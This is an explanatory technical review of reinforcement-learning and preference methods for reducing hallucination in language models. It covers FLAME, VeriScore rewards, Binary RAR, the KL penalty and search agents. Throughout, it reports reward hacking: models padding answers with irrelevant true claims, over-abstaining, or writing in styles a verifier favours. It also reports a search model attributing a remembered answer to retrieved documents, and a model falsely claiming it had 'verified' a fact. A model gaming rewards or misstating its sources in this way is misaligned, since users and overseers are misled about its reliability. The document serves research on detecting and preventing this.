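Training on the more accurate answers made the model much less accurate from memory. Lin and colleagues think this is because those answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to write unfamiliar details even when it had no basis for them. Ranking the model's own answers avoids this, but the gain here was small.

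FLAME applies this lesson to a 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow many kinds of instructions. An ordinary reward for helpfulness tends to favor long, detailed answers, which contain more false claims. Lin and colleagues therefore added separate preference pairs for factuality, but only for prompts that ask for facts. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than one trained the standard way, and a judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so it was no less helpful.

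Offline training is still in use. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate (the share of responses that a judge scored below 5 out of 10) in five of the seven models they tested. They then swapped the labels wherever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, and gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality. With these changes, six of the seven models hallucinated less than they had before training. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with that model's judgments rather than greater accuracy.

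In offline training, the pairs come from an earlier version of the model, so they don't cover the new kinds of errors it makes as it changes. A live reward scores the model's current answers at every step, but it also gives the model many more chances to find answers that score well for bad reasons.

### How a worse answer can score higher

Suppose a model answers the same question four times. Three of the answers make ten claims each, eight of them true, and score 0.8. The fourth makes three trivial claims, all true, and scores 1.0. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then favors the short answer, even though it has five fewer true claims than each of the others.

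Min and colleagues warned about this when they introduced FActScore. It measures precision, the share of claims that are correct, and ignores recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. VeriScore tries to account for both. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, then

P = F / T,  R = min(F / K, 1),  score = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the median number of claims that models make when answering prompts of that type. With K = 10, each long answer still scores 0.8 and the short one falls to 0.46. But an answer to a question that needs only three facts would also score 0.46, however good it is.

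The formula also doesn't check whether the claims are relevant. If a model adds ten true but irrelevant remarks to one of the long answers, precision rises to 18/20 = 0.9, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and the score rises from 0.8 to 0.95. FActScore's human annotators could mark facts as irrelevant, and those facts earned no credit. The automatic version checks only whether the source supports each fact.

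### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta ran into these problems when they used VeriScore as a live reward. They wanted to reduce unsupported claims from models that reason at length before answering. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that, on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, the share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for comparable models that don't reason first.

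They report that training for precision tends to shorten answers, and that rewarding detail as well can make answers irrelevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about Wildes's work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well because it was detailed and precise. In principle, a model could earn high scores by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question.

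Their reward adds up three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

F and T are again the numbers of supported claims and total claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, with each additional supported claim adding less than the one before. In the third term, J is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

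In the earlier example, the answer with eight true claims out of ten now gets 8/11 = 0.73 for precision, and the one with three out of three gets 3/4 = 0.75. With λ = 0.01, the detail term adds 0.022 to the long answer and 0.014 to the short one, so the short answer still scores higher. If the judge rates only the long answer above the original model's, μ = 0.1 raises its total to about 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the short one.

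#### Training and results

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered from memory throughout. A larger model wrote about 7,000 questions that call for factual answers. The starting model wrote ten responses to each of 3,000 of these questions, following two handwritten examples of careful reasoning about facts. Supervised fine-tuning then trained it to imitate the most precise response to each question. The researchers used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO, with four rollouts per question. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

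They also had to cut the time VeriScore took to check a response, from about two minutes to less than five seconds, which they did by sending out claims and searches in parallel. This took 32 GPUs, as many as they used to update the model.

These are the averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the starting model's.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
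|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The hallucination rate, here the share of claims that the evidence did not support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of supported claims rose by 23%. DPO was almost as good on precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers to the DPO model's. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, whereas the GRPO reward included the relevance judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on live answers.

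The gain in detail was uneven. The number of supported claims hardly changed on two of the six sets, but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on only 47.1% of these questions, so some of the added claims may have been padding.

When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model named a founder, gave 26 April 1738 as the founding date, and gave a figure of more than 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model gave 1736 as the founding year and left out the founder and the number of visits. Its reasoning also included a claim that it had previously "verified" the hospital's address, although it had no way to look anything up. The checker scores only the final answer, so it does not penalize such remarks.

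*Learning to Reason for Factuality* appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026, and *Only Say What You Know* uses its three-part reward as a baseline. The headline results, however, come from a model trained with λ = 0, which means that the reward had no detail term. The researchers also trained models with other combinations:

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
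|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment. The model made more supported claims than at the start, but the win rate fell below 50%, and the researchers suspect some of the claims were less relevant. The 1 in the denominator may have helped keep the answers long, because three true claims out of three score 0.75 while 30 out of 30 score 0.97.

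Adding the detail term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used VeriScore as a reward for Qwen3-8B. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

#### What the relevance judge can catch

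The judge in the reward is the original 8-billion-parameter model. It writes its own answer to the question, compares that with the trained model's answer, and picks the better one. It can therefore catch answers that drift into an unrelated topic, such as immigration law, or say too little to be useful. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also picked the trained model's answers slightly more than half the time, which suggests that the training did more than exploit quirks in the smaller model's judgments.

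The judge can't be relied on to catch false statements because it is instructed not to verify facts. It may favor an answer that includes an invented founder, for example. Only the precision term penalizes false claims. In an answer with 40 claims, replacing a true claim with a false one lowers the reward by 1/41, or about 0.024. Winning the comparison adds 0.1, enough to offset four false claims.

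The judge also sets a fixed standard, because J is 1 for any answer it prefers to the original model's. Once an answer meets that standard, making it more helpful doesn't increase this term. The model can even add some padding without losing reward, as long as the judge still prefers its answer.

The final tests used different models from those in the training reward, both to judge helpfulness and to check claims. But they still used the VeriScore method, which counts a claim as unsupported when Google's snippets are inconclusive. Some of the 23-point improvement could therefore come from the model learning to make claims that are easier to confirm. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that training against one checking system may adapt a model to that system's quirks. Because of the cost, they did not have human fact-checkers verify the answers.

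## Rewarding only answers in which no error is found

If a reward is based on the share of claims that are true, a model can make up for a false claim by adding enough true ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues prevented this with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). They released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. An answer earns 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction with the stored web pages and 1 otherwise, so adding true but irrelevant remarks can't make up for a contradiction.

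### From a chat prompt to a reward

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. GPT-4.1 selected prompts that call for checkable facts. For each prompt, the researchers ran a Google search and stored up to ten relevant pages. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages. All of this happened before training, so live searches did not slow training down.

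During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt from memory. For each answer, a program uses BM25, the word-matching method described earlier, to pick eight 512-token chunks from the stored pages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the answer and the chunks in a single pass, and returns a short reason and a score of 0 or 1. The chunks total about 4,100 tokens per answer, far less than VeriScore reads. Each training step covers 16 prompts, so the verifier scores about 256,000 answers in a typical run of 2,000 steps.

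The verifier is instructed to count wrong dates, numbers, names, causes and attributions as errors. It should accept paraphrases, reasonable inferences, omissions, and statements that the chunks neither mention nor contradict. If the stored pages report Bernardo Silva's transfer to Real Madrid, the answer "Manchester City" should earn 0. "Real Madrid" should earn 1, as should "I don't know" and a reply that says only that Silva is Portuguese.

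Longer answers are less likely to be rewarded under this rule. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the verifier catches every error, an answer with three claims passes 73% of the time, one with ten claims passes 35% of the time, and one with thirty passes only 4% of the time. A model can therefore raise its reward by making fewer claims, and the main question about the method is whether it drops the right ones.

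### Results

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with lower hallucination rates being better:

| Training | Long-form hallucination rate | Short-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
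| Reinforcement learning, claim share (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The long-form rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support. It is averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about real people, places and other things, many of them obscure. The short-form rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, a set of questions about famous and little-known subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. "I don't know" does not count as wrong. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares answers for general helpfulness, with a correction for length.

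On long answers, Binary RAR beat the claim-share reward by only three points. Nearly all of that gap came from biographies, where the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Binary RAR and 51.7% with the claim-share reward. On WildHallucinations the two were almost level, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose long-form rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with the claim-share reward. These tests count supported claims, much as VeriScore does, so Binary RAR did better even though the measure was closer to the claim-share reward than to its own. However, the researchers stopped the claim-share runs after 1,000 steps because longer training made the models less useful.

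The larger differences are in short answers and in helpfulness. The claim-share model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while the Binary RAR model lost less than one. The published examples show the claim-share model writing vaguer, higher-level text. Mathematics and coding scores barely changed under either reward, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the training prompts having little overlap with those subjects. The binary reward therefore explains why the quality of open-ended answers held up, but probably not why skill at mathematics did.

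Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 when the researchers corrected a factual error in the answer.

### Better knowledge or better selection

Before training, Qwen3-8B made 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. After training with Binary RAR it made 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. The number of incorrect claims thus fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained. (The totals imply a hallucination rate of 37% after training, lower than the 45.8% reported. The reported rate is probably an average over biographies, in which a short one counts as much as a long one.)

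If the model had learned new facts, we would expect it to make more correct claims, but it made slightly fewer on average. Some new correct claims may still have replaced others. In one published example about US states, the original model made false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model avoided these errors and added relevant examples of states named after royalty. It had no source to copy those examples from during training, so it most likely knew them already.

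The short-answer tests separate knowledge from selection more cleanly. The shares below follow from the error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions that Chen and colleagues report:

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

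On PopQA, the trained model abstained on an additional 46.8% of questions. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 points and correct ones by only 2.4. Abstaining at random on as many questions would have removed about 10 points of correct answers. The model's abstentions were less well targeted on GPQA, where wrong answers fell by 21.7 points and correct ones by 4.6, though random abstention would have removed 13 points of correct answers.

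The researchers also tested the model without letting it abstain. Its accuracy was then 20.6% on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 48.2%. So training barely changed how much the model knew, and nearly all of the improvement came from the model better choosing what to say.

The training still changed how the model answers from memory. Its weights must already have held some signal that separated facts it knew from guesses, and the training taught it to act on that signal. Users get fewer falsehoods but still have to look up any fact the model leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which compares rewards for long answers, concludes that strict rewards for sticking to evidence make answers safer but less detailed. The biographies here lost more than half their claims but almost none of their correct ones, so most of what the model cut was false.

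### Why the KL penalty matters

The reward alone never favors answering, because "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer. A model that always abstains therefore gets the highest possible reward. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) describes this as a general problem with rewards of 0 and 1. Every policy that produces only acceptable outputs gets the same top score, whether it produces many different outputs or repeats a single one.

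The KL penalty breaks the tie. For a single prompt, the training objective given earlier is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where both averages are over answers y that the model π writes. Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

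J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible policy. As noted earlier, it keeps the original odds between any two rewarded answers.

Suppose the original model answers a certain question wrongly with probability 0.70, answers correctly with probability 0.25 and abstains with probability 0.05. The best policy at different values of β is:

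| β | Wrong | Right | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

As β shrinks, the probability of wrong answers falls toward zero, while right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio of five to one. Dymetman proves that in this limit the best policy is the original model restricted to acceptable outputs, and that no other policy that produces only acceptable outputs is closer to the original in KL divergence. Chen and colleagues use the same property to argue that their method removes answers with errors without changing the distribution of error-free answers.

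The preference for answering is weak, however. At β = 0.003, the best policy scores about 0.996 on the objective and always abstaining scores about 0.991, so a small flaw in the verifier can reverse the preference. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers to this question but never rejects "I don't know". The average reward for a correct answer falls to 0.99, and the formula multiplies the odds of answering correctly rather than abstaining by exp(−0.01/0.003), or about 0.036. The best policy then abstains 85% of the time. At β = 0.001, it almost always abstains.

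Real training runs stop well before they reach these ideal policies, but the experiments show the same tendency. With β = 0.001, Chen and colleagues found that the model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Its hallucination rate fell, but so did its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers informative. The closeness of these two values suggests that developers would need to retune β for a new model or verifier.

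Dymetman gives another reason why a low β is risky. A real model may only be able to approximate the ideal policy. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them acceptable, one candidate policy is close to the ideal but produces acceptable outputs only 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is acceptable 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because a gain in acceptability outweighs almost any loss of variety. "I don't know" could easily be that single output, since it is an acceptable reply to almost any factual question.

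#### Only on the trained prompts

The derivation covers one prompt at a time, and the training objective averages the reward and KL penalty over the training prompts only. Training also changes the answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce them all, but the formula doesn't describe those changes.

In the worked example, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.25 to 0.83 because the reward removes the wrong answers that compete with it. On PopQA, whose questions were not in the training data, accuracy with abstention forbidden rose by only 0.4 points, which suggests that this gain did not carry over. The model did keep its habit of abstaining, which makes sense because declining to guess can help with any question, while making one date more likely helps only with the question it answers.

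Abstention also gives GRPO something to reinforce when the model never finds the right answer. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the group has no effect. But if the model abstains 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts abstains and receives a reward of 1, unlike the wrong answers. This depends on Qwen3 already being able to express uncertainty before training. If a model never did so, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce, as with Qwen3-8B and the film quotation in the experiment by Clay and colleagues.

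### Other ways to score the same answers

Chen and colleagues tested which features of Binary RAR matter by trying three rewards that share some of them. One made VeriScore binary by giving 1 to answers that scored at least 0.5. The model still became less helpful. An answer with false claims can reach this threshold if it contains enough true ones, so the model can still get the reward by padding its answers.

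Another variant kept the claim-by-claim scoring but counted only contradicted claims as errors. This should reduce noise, because every answer gets the same score if the search finds only irrelevant pages. The model responded by writing true but less relevant statements.

The third used the same verifier and evidence as Binary RAR, but had the verifier rate answers from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. GRPO makes this problem worse because it uses only the differences between rewards within a group. Suppose all eight answers are free of errors, but the verifier gives four of them 8 and the other four 9 because of their style. The advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had been false and four true. With a binary reward, all eight receive 1 and the group has no effect on training.

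The researchers conclude that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The experiments support this, since changing either feature made the model less helpful. But the same reward failed when β was too low, so the experiments don't show that a binary reward is safe in general.

### Errors that no page contradicts

A false statement earns full reward if none of the eight chunks contradicts it. This may be common, since search results were inconclusive for 42% of the claims that Song and colleagues had people check, and Binary RAR would let all of those pass. Binary RAR's evidence is also narrower, because it uses pages collected to fit the prompt before the model had written anything. Pages about a chemist may well refute a wrong birth year, but are unlikely to refute an invented story about the chemist's brother.

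Suppose that the 0.70 probability of a wrong answer in the earlier example includes a 0.10 probability of an error that the verifier cannot catch. These errors now earn the reward too, so by the formula the best policy answers correctly 62.5% of the time, abstains 12.5% of the time and gives an uncatchable wrong answer 25% of the time. The total error rate falls from 70% to 25%, but the remaining errors are the hardest to check, and they are now two and a half times as common.

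Some evidence suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. The long-form tests count a claim as an error if the evidence doesn't support it, so inventions would have kept the measured error rate high. Instead, the number of unsupported claims per biography fell by about three quarters. The rate also fell on WildHallucinations, which emphasizes obscure subjects. Perhaps the model learned to be more careful about uncertain claims in general, because it cannot distinguish the ones that the stored pages cover. However, the training left out prompts with fewer than three reliable pages, so the model had little practice on the subjects where uncatchable errors are most likely.

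Outdated pages are a problem here, as they are in claim-level scoring. If the stored pages predate Silva's transfer, the correct answer, "Real Madrid", receives a reward of 0.

### A much weaker result elsewhere

*Only Say What You Know* includes a second set of Binary RAR experiments, run by a different team on five models. These are VeriScore's precision and recall, averaged over five sets of prompts:

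| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 81.0% |

Precision hardly changed. The two Llama models made more supported claims after training without becoming more precise, which is nearly the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. The contrast is sharpest for Qwen3-8B on biographies, where precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original experiment but fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in the second.

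The two teams used different checking systems, but that probably doesn't explain the absence of a 30-point gain. Their training probably differed too. *Only Say What You Know* does not give the number of steps, the value of β or the prompts for its Binary RAR runs, and the original experiments show that β alone can determine whether a model is useful or says very little. The second team was also using Binary RAR as a baseline for its own method, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than the method they are proposing. The second team's results suggest that Binary RAR is hard to apply successfully from its published description, but they don't refute the original results.

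Other factuality methods have had similar trouble. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of them, including FLAME and the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but not Binary RAR. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. When they trained the same Llama model with each method and tested every version the same way, they found no significant overall improvement on the original model. Some of these runs were much smaller than the published ones, and the run with the three-part reward had only a tenth of the training. But Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the source of evidence or the judge changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. The 24-point drop in Qwen3-8B's long-form hallucination rate is larger than most such effects, but so far only the original team's experiments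 have shown it.

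## Telling answers based on evidence from answers based on memory

A model that searches while it answers can still answer from memory. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a Search-R1 model that was asked where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. The documents it retrieved covered the price, the signing date and the later ceremonies in New Orleans and St. Louis, but none mentioned Paris. The model still answered Paris and attributed this to the search results. Because the answer was correct, it earned the full reward.

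An outcome reward does not depend on where an answer came from. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem, because the reward does not identify which part of the rollout deserves credit. Reinforcing a true memory does little harm in itself, but the update also reinforces guessing when evidence is missing, and on other questions the guess will be wrong.

Huang, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each rollout's reasoning depended on the information supplied to the model. They use the term "evidence fabrication" for reasoning that did not, and found it in 16.1% of rollouts from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. The rate was 7.6% among right answers and 24.1% among wrong ones. This implies that roughly 23% of the answers with fabricated evidence were right, compared with 54% of the rest. Some of that gap probably exists because harder questions make a model more likely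 both to guess and to be wrong.

Human readers found more unsupported answers. In *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read 180 correct answers that a Search-R1 model had given after searching. The retrieved passages fully supported 47.2% of the answers and did not support 17.2% at all. The annotators required the passages to supply every fact the answer needed, which is a stricter test than whether the reasoning depended on the passages.

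### Training on questions with missing evidence

An incomplete document collection encourages such guesses. Search-R1 and many later systems search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared this copy with the documents listed as evidence in three sets of multi-step questions and found that 295,331 of those documents were absent. The listed evidence was missing for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions they drew from the three sets.

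These questions can affect training even when the model can't find the evidence, because it may still answer some of them from memory. A group of eight rollouts has no effect if all its rewards are equal. A Search-R1 model got 1,697 of the 3,321 questions right at least once, including 831 that it got right every time. The remaining 866 of those 1,697 groups mixed right and wrong answers, so nearly 10% of the training set produced updates that may have rewarded memory rather than retrieval. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such groups.

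Some of these successes may have been luck. Many comparison questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two films came out first, and a model that guesses at random will get a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of groups of eight. Cheng, Ma and colleagues counted about 46% of the test questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the three sets, as involving a comparison. Another document could also have contained the missing fact. But the reward did not reflect a good search if the model remembered or guessed the answer.

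Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters using four methods. Search-R1 gives an outcome reward only. The other three also assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from similar states. IGPO rewards a search according to how much it raises the model's probability of producing the reference answer. Tree-GRPO branches a rollout partway through and compares the branches. The table shows average exact-match scores on five datasets, with every model using the completed corpus at test time:

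| Method | All questions, incomplete corpus | Answerable questions only, either corpus | All questions, completed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7% | 45.8–46.1% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 44.1% | 45.8–46.0% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 43.7% | 46.8–47.9% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 44.0–44.9% | 44.6% |

The middle column is the most informative. Dropping the 3,321 questions without evidence improved every method, even though it removed more than a third of the training data. With those questions gone, the choice of training corpus made little difference. The questions without evidence were therefore harming training.

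Training with the completed corpus raised scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points over training with the incomplete one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that completing the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. This is true for Search-R1 and IGPO, which gained more than the 4.9 points separating the best method from the worst, but not for GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, which gained less.

Huang, Tang and colleagues replaced the correct passages with misleading ones for 5% of the training questions, choosing questions that the model could already answer from memory. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.1% to 18.2%. The increase is small, but we would expect it if rewarding correct answers teaches a model to answer from memory whenever the passages don't support the correct answer.

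Their experiments and those of Cheng, Ma and colleagues both use the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so some of the fabrication that their rewards are meant to correct may come from the missing documents.

### Rewarding individual searches

Process rewards are one response to the credit problem. Zhao and colleagues compared their four methods in five settings, varying the model and the format in which it calls the search tool. "Native" means the tool-call format that the models learned before this training, and "tags" means the simple markers that Search-R1 uses. These are again average exact-match scores:

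| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The plain outcome reward came first in three of the five settings, though by less than a point in two of them. The rankings can also change with batch size. In the fourth row, doubling the batch from 32 questions to 64 raised Search-R1 from 39.6% to 44.9%, enough to put it first. IGPO did especially badly with the base model, perhaps because that model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a search has helped.

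The researchers also examined the searches by giving the untrained model the same search history at each step of a rollout and having it write its own next query. The Search-R1 model's queries had a recall of 37.2% for the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. The outcome reward had taught the model to avoid retrieving the same documents again, but not to write better individual queries. GiGPO raised recall from 40.0% to 49.6%, but its model searched less often. IGPO's model made three searches per question on average, and 40% of what it retrieved overlapped with earlier results. Tree-GRPO lowered recall and increased the overlap, so crediting individual steps did not reliably produce better searches.

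A later experiment is more favorable to process rewards. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, wrote 14,000 training questions from facts whose source passages were in the corpus, so no question lacked evidence. They recorded which passages answer each part of a question so that they could reward a search for finding one of those passages.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it requires establishing that the king was Naratheinkha, that his father was Narathu, and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. In one rollout, a search found evidence for the first and last facts but not for the link between father and son. An outcome reward gives this search no credit unless the final answer is right, while the new reward gives it credit for two of the three facts.

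The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on seven datasets. With the outcome reward alone, its average F1 score was 51.3. Adding the search credit to the reward for the whole rollout raised this to 52.6, while giving the credit only to the tokens of the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.3. Adding the credit to the whole rollout helps less because GRPO then spreads it over every token, including those in needless searches and a bad final answer.

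By contrast, Jin and colleagues had earlier rewarded rollouts whose retrieved passages contained the reference answer, and this didn't reliably help. An answer string can appear in an irrelevant passage, and their bonus applied to the whole rollout. Huang, Hou and colleagues found a gain despite also using a string check and a whole-rollout bonus, so differences in the questions and models probably matter too. However, they used the seven test sets to make development decisions, which may have inflated the gain somewhat.

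When the two models had found similar amounts of evidence, their answers were about equally good. The extra reward mainly improved the model's ability to find evidence, and did not noticeably change how well it used that evidence. A model can retrieve the right passage and still answer without using it, so rewarding retrieval solves only part of the credit problem.

### Having the model declare its source

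Huang, Tang and colleagues address the problem by separating what the model recalls from what it retrieves. Whenever the model writes a query, the software sends it to the search engine. It also gives the query to the same model in a fresh prompt, without the reasoning so far, and asks it to list relevant facts from memory. The software then adds both sets of results to the rollout, labeled "external" and "internal". Before answering, the model must declare which source it is using. The reward, before normalization, is

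R = R_answer + 0.2 · R_format + 0.1 · R_match

R_answer is 1 if the answer matches the reference, R_format is 1 if the rollout follows the required format, and R_match is 1 if the answer agrees with the declared source. In the Louisiana example, a model that declared "external" and answered "Paris" would lose the 0.1 for R_match. It would keep the 0.1 if it declared "internal" and Paris appeared in its list of recalled facts.

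The average exact-match score of the 3-billion-parameter model was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. These are the rates of evidence fabrication:

| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Separate sources, no match reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Separate sources with match reward (SOAR) | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

Most of the improvement came from separating the sources, which lowered the overall rate by 9.3 points. The match reward lowered it by another 2.7 points.

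The larger drop may partly reflect how GPT-5.6 Sol judged the rollouts. It was told to check whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the information block. That block contains only retrieved passages for Search-R1, but for SOAR it also contains facts the model recalled. So the same guess from memory could count as fabricated in a Search-R1 rollout but as grounded in a SOAR rollout where the model had first written it down as a recalled fact. People agreed with the judge on 197 of 200 decisions, but they applied the same criteria, so this doesn't show whether the comparison is fair.

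Labeling an answer as coming from memory is still useful, since readers can then treat it with more caution. But a 4% fabrication rate does not mean that retrieved documents supported the other 96% of answers.

The match reward also has gaps. By default it uses exact matching for speed, so a passage that mentions Paris in another context could satisfy it, while a correct paraphrase could fail. It checks only the final answer, so on multi-step questions it can miss errors in the facts used to reach that answer. A wrong answer can also earn the 0.1 if it is consistent with its source, as when the model recalls a false date, labels its source "internal" and repeats the date.

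Replacing the exact-match check with Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed average accuracy (41.6% and 41.9%). The researchers conclude that exact matching captures most of the signal. However, they compared the two versions only on accuracy, and a better check would be more likely to affect how often the model fabricates evidence.

### Checking whether the reasoning uses the passages

Another approach is to grade the written reasoning between searches. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, define three measures of what they call faithfulness:

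- Think–search faithfulness is whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- Information–think faithfulness is whether the reasoning after a search uses the passages and agrees with them.
- Think–answer faithfulness is whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

The middle measure comes closest to the credit problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 56.4% of the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model's reasoning passages on HotpotQA met this standard. For a version trained with an added reward for correct formatting, the share was only 23.6%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop, because the second version was slightly more accurate, at 43.6% against 43.3%. It tended to go straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found.

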